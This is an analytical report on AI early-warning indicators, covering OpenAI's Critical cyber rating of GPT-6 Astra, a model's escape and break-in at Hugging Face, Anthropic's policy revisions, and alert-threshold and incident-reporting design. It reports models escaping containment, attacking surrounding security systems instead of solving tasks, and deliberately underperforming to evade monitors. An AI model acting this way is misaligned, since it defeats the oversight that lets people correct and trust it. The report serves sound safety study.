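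OpenAI released the model two days later with some functions switched off. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that users could use it to review code for security flaws but not to create exploits, and that trusted users would get more functions later. OpenAI warned that the safeguards might raise false alarms and stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

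### The case that the indicator worked

OpenAI acted within a day, without proof. "Cannot rule out" implies a low cut-off, which is appropriate under the cost-loss rule when a loss could reach hundreds of billions of dollars. In January 2020 SAGE's scientists also faced great uncertainty, but their conditions led only to a review.

The evidence gathered afterwards supported the rating, and the extra weeks seem to have produced better safeguards. When tests tried to trick the models into helping with forbidden cyber work, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for Sol. If attempts were independent, someone who tried five times would have a 36 per cent chance of getting through at least once with Astra and a 93 per cent chance with Sol. OpenAI also has other defences, such as classifiers that look for abuse. Staff also gave models very hard tasks to see whether they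 would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the tasks. Without the usual safeguards, Sol tried this in 56 per cent of runs, and Astra never did.

In *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*, Constantin (2026) thought OpenAI might be the first leading laboratory to slow a model's development because of what the model could do. Most of the experts quoted or described in *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns* (Muncaster, 2026) welcomed the move.

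### The case that it fired too late

In the Hugging Face incident, containment had failed before the indicator fired. According to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, the company was not monitoring the model that escaped, because it had underestimated what the model could do. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as saying that with AI "you should expect the unexpected".

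Astra, the first model that OpenAI has rated Critical, was not involved in the Hugging Face break-in, so the models that were involved fell below the Critical threshold. The Critical warning did not fire before this harm because OpenAI had set the threshold above the level of ability at which the harm occurred. The High threshold did call for protection against misbehaving models, but only before large-scale internal use. OpenAI believes the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the incident.

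The company also had time to prepare. In April 2025 it wrote that it expected to update its framework before any of its models became Critical. Sixteen months later, and six months after its first High model in cybersecurity, it had not done so. On 18 August it promised a revision, but on 1 September it rated Astra using the old definitions. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that most of the framework dates from 2023.

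The missing update matters because the framework requires a halt until OpenAI has specified a Critical standard. OpenAI paused only the work on Astra that fell short of its new controls. This complies with the rule if the controls it listed on 7 August amount to a Critical standard, but the framework contains no such standard to check them against.

The delay was short. Astra came out 27 days after the first announcement, and OpenAI restarted the large run ten days after telling the public it was on hold. OpenAI had set the threshold, run most of the tests it reported, judged its own safeguards and stood to earn money from the release. John Strand, who owns a security company, told Muncaster that the developers could not be trusted to police themselves because they had warned everyone else that safeguards were needed and then failed to use them.

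Another security executive, Nick Mo, made the opposite objection. He said openly available models already had similar abilities, so restricting legitimate customers only made defence harder. If he is right, the restrictions prevent only a small share of the harm and are harder to justify.

The most worrying evidence is in OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with Astra. OpenAI uses the model's written reasoning to monitor it, and Astra's reasoning is less revealing than Sol's. When researchers pushed Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected. An indicator based on test scores works only while models try their best. OpenAI found less misbehaviour overall in Astra than in Sol, and the evasion results come mostly from tests in which staff told the model to hide. But a later model that did the same unprompted could stay below an alert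 threshold indefinitely.

OpenAI responded quickly, but the level at which the indicator triggered is hard to defend. It is also unclear whether the company would have acted as fast on the test results alone. The two-week pause in training followed the Hugging Face incident, while the restrictions on Astra's functions resulted from its rating. OpenAI stressed that its new measures were not simply a reaction to the incident, but having just broken into someone else's systems gave it reasons for caution beyond those in its framework.

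### The lead time

Results from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, show how quickly these abilities arrived. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to defeat the institute's small, weakly defended test network. On 1 December the institute reported, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, that both models had taken over its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. They had no help, and the institute had not planted a way in. GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was 168 dollars.

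The conditions favoured the models. The institute had turned off the safeguards, no defenders fought back, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The results measure the models' capabilities rather than what a customer could make them do. The institute still thinks they support the Critical rating for both models.

If the institute had used a win on the small network as its alert threshold, the alert would have fired in April. In early September, about five months later, OpenAI released a model that could defeat the hardest network. Bank supervisors spent longer than that, seven months, on an enforcement agreement that they never delivered. Two results can't establish a trend, particularly since nobody knows how much harder the second network was. But OpenAI's own thresholds give a similar interval, with High in February and Critical in August.

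Careful testing can take longer than that. In explaining a policy change, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had supported a long laboratory trial to find out how much its models helped people with biology. The results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. The institute published its confirmation of OpenAI's rating 89 days after the release, although it may have shared some findings privately earlier.

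### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic revised its policy five times in 2026, with the largest change on 24 February. The company had previously described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards, which implied that it would pause if it could not provide them. The new version removed this language and presents the strictest safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry.

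Anthropic gives two main reasons. One is that the thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue that the risk is low, but passing those tests does not prove that the risk is high. In such cases it has applied the safeguards anyway, as it did in May 2025. The other is that if Anthropic paused alone, it argues, developers with weaker protections would set the pace.

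The cost-loss rule shows when the second argument works. Suppose a pause would cost 1 billion dollars and a catastrophe would cost 200 billion. If Anthropic had a clear lead and pausing averted half of the expected harm, pausing would be worthwhile if the probability of catastrophe were above 1 per cent. If several rivals were about to release similar models, pausing might avert only 2 per cent of the harm, and the probability would have to be above 25 per cent. Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations similar to the clear-lead case. One is when it has an extremely capable model and clear evidence that no rival will soon match it. The other is when every rival with such a model can show strong safety measures.

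The weak point is the 2 per cent estimate of how much good a pause would do, because it comes from the company that would lose money by pausing. A pause might do more good than that if it changed what rivals and governments do. Williams and Freund think a pause would have been a credible signal of serious risk and could have prompted others to act.

They were critical of the change at first but came to view it more favourably. The old policy already had an escape clause that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if rivals did not match them, and they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to announce that a model had reached a threshold, because the announcement would trigger expensive measures. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, makes a similar point about the escape clause in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, but concedes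 that people could easily have thought the policy was a binding promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reports that many close observers believe Anthropic broke its commitments.

Two less noticed changes also weaken the policy as a warning system. Anthropic used to have a threshold for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, and promised to explain how it had reduced the risks once a model reached it. The new threshold is much higher. A model reaches it by replacing all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation roughly doubles the speed of AI progress. Anthropic writes that it may be sensible to add earlier thresholds. The February version also dropped its references to cyberattacks, which Anthropic had been assessing but had never made a formal category. Six months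 later, OpenAI gave its first Critical rating, for cybersecurity.

Other parts became stronger. Anthropic must now publish a risk report on its models every three to six months, and the reports must cover some models it uses only internally. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to demand an outside review of a report. In July, however, the company stopped requiring that all staff with regular clearance see the complete reports, and now requires only that at least 200 employees see them.

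### OpenAI's rule and its practice

OpenAI's written rule on Critical models was still unusually strict when Astra reached that level, and the company interpreted it narrowly, but in practice it took more precautions than ever before. It now requires stronger evidence that a model behaves as intended throughout training, and staff cannot use a model internally until it passes an alignment test, which checks for unwanted behaviour. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described these safeguards, from isolated research environments to monitoring after release. In May, OpenAI (2026) had explained in a separate document how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union, but it kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

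OpenAI, too, may relax its safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. It must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must publicly acknowledge the change and stay more protective than the rival.

In 2026, Anthropic weakened its promise to pause and offered more disclosure in return. OpenAI's promise stayed the same on paper until at least September, and the company paused some work for some weeks. That partial pause is better evidence of what a company will do than a promise of a full one, but it is only one case, and OpenAI expected to solve the problem quickly.

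### The dismissal of three safety researchers

The tests depend on people who are willing to report bad results. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

A more serious dispute began on 9 October, when OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press gives both accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests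 before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, an outside organization that evaluates AI models, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job.

Both accounts could be partly true. A company with a model that can find unknown security flaws has good reason to set rules on what leaves the company, and an employee can break those rules while raising a real concern. To judge between the accounts, an outsider would need to know what the messages contained, how clearly the rules covered them, and whether colleagues who had broken the rules in similar ways kept their jobs.

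The effect on other staff depends less on who is right than on what they hear. Morrison and Milliken found that employees learn from colleagues whether speaking up is safe, and many will have heard only that three people who worked on safety lost their jobs after a dispute about an outside evaluator. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement. They have an interest in saying so, but the fear is plausible. If it is justified, OpenAI will find it hard to notice, because staff would report fewer concerns.

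OpenAI's framework lets any employee raise concerns about violations and ask for a summary of test results. Anthropic's policy offers more protection in writing. Staff can report anonymously, reports about the Responsible Scaling Officer must go to at least one board member, and the company promises to protect staff from retaliation for reporting. But that promise covers reports that the company has broken its own policy, and it does not clearly extend to what an employee tells an outside evaluator, which was the issue in the dispute at OpenAI.

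## Designing AI indicators that prompt a response

The cases so far suggest seven features that would make people more likely to act on an AI indicator:

- a named owner;
- a first step cheap enough to take at a low probability;
- a stated probability and lead time;
- a channel that bypasses the team whose work is in question;
- money and staff set aside in advance;
- a public reason for any change of threshold;
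- a log of alerts and what followed.

Nobody has tested these measures on AI developers, who have had few alerts so far. Reserving money, stating a probability and keeping a log have some support from experiments or comparisons in other fields. The argument for a cheap first step is mainly arithmetic, and the other three are supported by analogy with individual failures.

### Features with evidence from other fields

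The best evidence is for setting money aside, which got cash to households in Bangladesh before the 2020 flood peaked. An AI developer would instead need to set aside engineers, security staff and computing power. If it had promised all its computing power to training, it would have to take some back from a team after an alert, and the team would probably object.

The European Union's AI Act has a voluntary code of practice that gives developers of the most advanced models one way to comply. Developers who sign the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the code promise that their management will oversee the allocation of staff, money, information and computing power to the people responsible for risk, but the chapter gives no amounts. It would be more useful to reserve specific resources, such as 15 engineers whom the person responsible for an indicator can call in on the day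 it is triggered.

Under the cost-loss rule, a cheap first step can be worthwhile even when the probability of harm is low. Suppose a dangerous model would cause a loss of 2 billion dollars. Deeper tests, in an environment cut off from the internet, cost 1 million and would avert a twentieth of the loss, so they are worthwhile if the probability that the model is dangerous is above 1 per cent. Delaying the release costs 300 million and would avert half the loss, so it is worthwhile only above 30 per cent. At 10 per cent, the company should run the tests, but if delay were its only option, it should do nothing. The Bangladesh plan also had a cheap early trigger, but the researchers did not measure what it contributed.

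Stating the probability improved the decisions of the students in LeClerc's study more than reducing false alarms did. Signatories of the EU code must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier they have already reached, and they may give a range or a probability distribution. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) studied forecasts of AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. They note that a decision-maker learns little from a forecast of 20 per cent about whether an action would change the figure. An alert should therefore give the probability with and without the response. For example, it might give a 5 per cent chance that a model reaches the capability threshold before the safeguards are ready if work starts today, and a 20 per cent chance if work starts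 in a month.

Such estimates may be too low. Sarma and colleagues describe an experiment from 2021 to 2023 in which AI experts and people with excellent forecasting records both underestimated progress on standard AI tests. The actual results fell at the extreme upper end of their predictions.

A log of alerts would show whether a company's estimates have the same fault. From 2011 to 2015 an American intelligence research agency sponsored a forecasting tournament, and systematic scoring identified people and methods that did substantially better than the baseline. A developer's log should record the date of each alert, the estimated probability, the response, and whether a model later reached the threshold. The last entry should not depend on whether harm occurred, since a good response can prevent harm and make a correct alert look false. People must also be able to correct old entries.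 For example, Israeli intelligence learned only during the war that its April 2023 warning about Hamas had been nearly right.

A single company will have few alerts a year, so it will learn slowly from its own log. From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services will produce a report on the AI incidents reported to it. Johnson (2025) reports that this document will be anonymized, so the public will not know which models were involved. Readers could use it to estimate how often incidents happen, but not to judge which companies' indicators work.

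### Features that rest on analogy

Each AI indicator should have a named owner. Rajan's warning at the IMF had none. Signatories of the EU code must assign oversight, ownership, monitoring and assurance to particular people, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. But a named owner is not enough. Silicon Valley Bank had a dedicated supervisory team that knew about the bank's weaknesses and still moved slowly. The owner also needs the authority to take the first step without asking the executive who wants to release the model.

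A bypass channel would help with warnings like V.'s about Hamas. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, suggests copying CRITIC, a system that American agencies set up in 1959 to send urgent intelligence to the President and other top officials. In its first year, CRITIC cut delivery time from nine and a half hours to less than one, but this doesn't show that decisions improved. The President received plenty of reports about bin Laden in 2001, and domestic agencies still did little. CRITIC also kept a filter, since as of 1979 any official could write a message but only the National Security Agency could transmit it.

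Hastings-Woodhouse also proposes a dissent channel that must resolve concerns, not just record them. A representative would speak for the employee, who could stay anonymous. Dibble measured a reluctance to deliver bad news, which this arrangement might also reduce.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. It also protects employees who report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with authority over them or the problem. These recipients do not include outside evaluators such as METR, so the law does not clearly protect the kind of contact at issue in the OpenAI dispute.

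Silicon Valley Bank changed its risk model after breaching a limit, which is a reason to make AI developers publicly justify changes to their thresholds. California requires a large developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Signatories of the EU code keep a changelog explaining how and why they changed their frameworks, and give the EU's AI Office the new version within five business days of approving it. Both rules let a company change a threshold first and explain later. A stricter rule would make the company publish its reasons before the change took effect, and would apply the old threshold to any model already in testing.

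Publishing its reasons may not stop a company from relaxing a threshold. Anthropic did so in February 2026 when it dropped its promise to pause. But outsiders could at least dispute those reasons.

### Where to set the alert threshold

A company has to choose its capability threshold before it can set a lower alert threshold. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) argues that misuse thresholds should follow from expected harm, taking into account how the developer releases the model. It proposes a minimum threshold for cyber risk, though with important uncertainties in the numbers. Data on biological weapons are scarcer, and the estimate still needs experts' judgments of how much a model helps at each stage.

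Suppose a company measures a model's hacking skill by the longest task it can complete, in the hours a skilled person would need. The capability threshold is 40 hours. The measured ability doubles every four months, the company tests every two months, and new safeguards take four months to build. In the worst case, a model scores just below the alert threshold in one test, and the company discovers that the model has passed it only at the next test, two months later. Building the safeguards takes another four months. Over those six months the ability grows by a factor of 2^(6/4), or about 2.8, so the alert threshold must be about 14 hours (40 divided by 2.8), or 35 per cent of the capability threshold.

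A model that can do just under 14 hours' work in January can do about 20 in March, when the alert fires, and 40 in July, when the safeguards are ready. In general, the alert threshold as a share of the capability threshold is

2^(−(test interval + time to build safeguards) / doubling time).

| Situation | Alert threshold as share of capability threshold | In hours |
|---|---|---|
| The example above | 35% | 14 |
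| Tests every month | 42% | 17 |
| Safeguards take two months | 50% | 20 |
| The company also needs a month to decide | 30% | 12 |
| The ability doubles every two months | 13% | 5 |

A company can gain as much time by deciding a month sooner as by building safeguards a month faster. The speed at which the model's ability grows matters most, and the company does not control it. If the company sets its alert threshold at 14 hours, expecting the ability to double every four months, and it doubles every three, the model can reach 40 hours six weeks before the safeguards are ready. Tests can also understate what a model can do. If a test finds only 70 per cent of the real ability, the alert threshold should be about 10 hours instead of 14.

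### Sudden jumps

The calculation assumes smooth growth. Suppose a model manages 10 hours in one test and its successor manages 45 in the next. The company passes both thresholds on the same day, with safeguards still four months away. To keep its full lead time, it would have needed an alert threshold of about 4 hours, which it could have known only by knowing the size of the jump in advance. A threshold that low would also trigger alerts for many harmless models, so it could justify only a response that takes very few resources.

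A jump of this kind may already have happened on the UK AI Security Institute's hardest network, which GPT-6 Astra completed but GPT-5.6 Sol did not. Some of the difference may come from counting only completed attacks. If an attack has 30 steps and a model gets each one right 80 per cent of the time, it completes about one attack in 800. At 99 per cent, it completes about three in four. A test that gives credit for each step would show the improvement much earlier.

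Stelling and colleagues criticize how often Google tests its models, giving it 10 per cent on this measure. Google says it may test more often if progress suggests that its safety buffer is no longer adequate, but by the time anyone notices a jump in ability, it may be too large to prepare for. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends reporting at regular intervals, after each set increase in effective compute, and whenever a model shows an ability on an agreed list. This would catch some jumps sooner, but building safeguards would still take four months. The company therefore also needs to build safeguards in advance or adopt a rule that work on the model stops until they are ready.

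### An indicator for incidents

Unlike capability tests, which measure what a model could do, incident records show what models have done. Suppose a company counts every time one of its AI agents enters a computer system without permission, even if it does no damage. These events have happened independently, twice a month on average. The company sets the trigger at six in a month. The owner must then hear within a day, and the security team must restrict the agents' network access while it investigates.

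If nothing has changed, six or more events will occur by chance in about 1.7 per cent of months, so a trigger of six events would produce a false alarm about every five years. If the true rate has tripled, this trigger would fire in 55 per cent of months, and the company would probably notice within two months. A trigger of five events would fire in 71 per cent of months after such a change but would produce a false alarm about every 19 months. The lower trigger is probably better, because restricting network access for a few days does little harm.

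The company should divide its count of events by the amount of work its agents do, since twice as many agents would produce about twice as many events. The count may also rise because staff have become better at noticing events. Some events, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), are so serious that a single one should prompt a response.

### Reporting deadlines in the EU and California

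Developers must meet the external deadlines below. The EU deadlines come from the European Commission's code and apply to its signatories. A developer that has not signed must show in another way that it complies with the AI Act.

| Place | Event | Whom to tell | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | 2 days |
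| EU | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | Same | 5 days |
| EU | A person's death | Same | 10 days |
| EU | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | Same | 15 days |
| California | Any "critical safety incident" | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days |
| California | A critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | An appropriate authority, such as the police | 24 hours |

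In the EU, the reporting period starts when the developer knows or reasonably suspects that its model was involved in an incident. The developer must then update its report at least every four weeks and send a final one within 60 days of resolving the incident. New York has also passed a law with a 72-hour reporting deadline, which applies from January 2027, according to Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*.

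California's definition is narrow. A critical safety incident is one of four things:

- somebody gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, or changes or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materializes, which means that a model helps to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or causes over 1 billion dollars in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds;
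- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

A signatory of the EU code would probably have had five days to report a breach like the break-in at Hugging Face. The public accounts mention no deaths or injuries, so in California the developer would probably have had to report it only if the model had also deceived the company in the way the law describes.

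California's office must review developers' reports and may pass them to the Governor, the Legislature or the federal government, but the law requires no further action. Members of the public can also report incidents through the state's portal, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. Large developers must also send the office a summary of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. An ability that doubles every four months grows by about two thirds in that time.

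### When an incident calls for an international response

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, propose eight criteria for deciding whether several countries need to respond together. An assessor works through them in order:

1. Was AI a cause of the incident?
2. Does an existing rule exclude it, for example because it is military?
3. Did a model help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did its weights leave the developer, or did the developer lose control of it? If so, the assessor escalates at once, even if no harm has occurred.
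4. Does the incident share a cause with other recent ones? If so, the assessor judges them together.
5. Has a recognized kind of harm occurred, and does it reach level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale of severity?
6. Does containing the incident require more than one country?
7. Has permanent damage in one country affected others?
8. Was it a near miss that exposed a fault other developers or countries may share?

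Severe incidents that spread across borders also trigger an international response. When less severe incidents have wider lessons, countries share information or offer help. The assessor discards all other incidents.

The third criterion follows the World Health Organization's rules, under which a country must report any case of smallpox or SARS, however many people are ill. A developer may detect a theft of model weights but cannot see what the thief does next, so a rule that waits for confirmed harm will usually be too late. Gomez and colleagues say that most EU and Californian definitions have this fault. The EU code partly avoids it, since its five-day deadline covers the theft itself. The health rules also show the limits of a duty to report, since they were in force in January 2020 while officials in Wuhan were restricting what doctors could report.

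The researchers applied their criteria to ten incidents. Five warranted an international response, two warranted shared information and three warranted neither. Grouping related events made the greatest difference. For example, the Grok chatbot produced about 6,700 sexualized or other intimate images of people without their consent every hour at the peak, but no single image would have passed the severity test. Even after grouping, a strict reading of the scale put the images no higher than level 3 in any category, because the scale has no good measure for harm to dignity.

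Some harms are always present at some level, so a trigger that fired whenever they occurred would fire constantly. OpenAI reports, for example, that about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Gomez and colleagues therefore propose treating such harms as banks treat fraud, by agreeing on a normal level and escalating when the rate or severity departs from it. The count of unauthorized entries above works the same way.

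*When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, by Gomez and Machado, applies its criteria to ten incidents. This tests whether the criteria catch serious events, but not how often they would escalate trivial ones, which would require putting ordinary incidents through the same steps. The researchers also applied the criteria themselves, and officials from several countries might disagree about the answers. According to the paper's summary, some state influence campaigns left no trace in any developer's systems, and only intelligence agencies and journalists found them. An indicator that depends on developers' reports would miss such campaigns.

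### The case against automatic triggers

Sarma and colleagues warn against treating AI indicators as "trip wires" that automatically set off a response. AI systems have passed professional examinations, reached the top of tests meant to last for years, and gained users very quickly, yet policy did not change dramatically after any single milestone. They think this is partly because thresholds are hard to specify in advance, people dispute their significance at the time, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody can fully foresee. They would use indicators to organize regular assessments, without committing anyone to a particular response.

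A fixed test score can be a poor trigger for action. On MMLU, a broad test of expert knowledge, GPT-3 scored about 43 per cent in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4 per cent in 2023, close to the score of human experts. But GPT-4 could guess a missing answer option 57 per cent of the time, which suggests it may have seen some of the test during training. A government that had chosen 85 per cent as its trigger might have acted on a score that meant much less than it expected.

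The milestones are weaker evidence, because no government had agreed to do anything when AI reached them. They show that a milestone changes little without an agreed response, which supporters of triggers also believe. Sarma and colleagues themselves recommend explicit triggers for reassessment, such as AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own or automating more than half of AI research. A reassessment does little damage if the threshold proves meaningless, but it may be the only thing that happens, as in Britain in early 2020.

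### Planning for the ability to respond

Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, would have governments ask what they must be able to do in a crisis instead of which crisis is likeliest. Their method has four steps:

1. Write a varied set of scenarios for four kinds of crisis: loss of control of AI, concentration of power, biological attack and cyberattack. For each kind they choose three yes-or-no features, such as whether somebody intends the outcome, and look for a scenario that fits each of the eight combinations. This keeps one danger from dominating, as terrorism did in 12 of 15 American planning scenarios.
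2. List the things a government might have to do, each as an action and a target, such as containing a model already in use.
3. For each scenario, judge whether the action would help, whether a competent government could take it without preparation, whether anything could replace it, and what damage it might do.
4. Rank the actions by a rule the government chooses, such as preferring those that help in most scenarios and rarely backfire.

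In a pilot, the researchers rated 13 actions and judged that governments would need to prepare in advance for all but one. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 had no substitute, so the response could fail if any one of those was unavailable. Coordination within government and between countries came near the top under most ranking rules. If that result holds, governments could start work on coordination before they agree on how likely each danger is. The researchers suggest naming a lead institution for each kind of crisis and checking which relationships with AI companies and allies would work in an emergency, both of which would take few resources.

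The ranking is tentative because the team did the rating themselves and covered only 13 of 65 actions, each rated at most twice. Taiwan's use of its SARS-era command centre against COVID-19 gives the general idea some support. But someone still has to decide to act, and Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors decided too late. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method identifies what a government should have ready but not when it should act.

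### The reply from supporters of if-then commitments

An if-then commitment is a promise to take a specified action if a model shows a specified ability. Supporters argue that it settles who will act and how, without anyone having to predict when the ability will appear. Mengesha and colleagues agree, but think states should also be able to verify and enforce companies' promises. Zhang and colleagues want Chinese regulators to require such commitments from developers, and compare them to fire-resistant building codes, which prevent fires, rather than to fire escapes.

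Thresholds are hard to set, but supporters can respond by using more than one. A July 2025 Chinese framework from Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI has "yellow lines" that call for more protection and oversight and "red lines" that can stop development or release. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends setting reporting thresholds very conservatively while the science of testing is young, well below the level that would trigger a pause. A badly placed yellow line then only creates some extra work. Waiting for a better threshold would leave somebody to choose one during the crisis, with a release or an election at stake.

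They can also point to OpenAI's quick restrictions on Astra. But OpenAI judged its own compliance, and Mengesha and colleagues argue that voluntary restraint tends to fail under commercial pressure without outside verification, and that disagreement about where a threshold lies can block joint action, as it has in climate negotiations.

Much of the dispute concerns expensive measures, but some measures can be triggered more automatically than others. In the hacking example, a score of 14 hours could automatically start deeper tests and call in the reserved engineers, because a false alarm would do little harm. At 40 hours, work on the model could stop by default unless a named executive published reasons for continuing. Officials would still decide whether to order cloud companies to shut down an escaped model, and they would need the legal power to give that order and a way to find the model.
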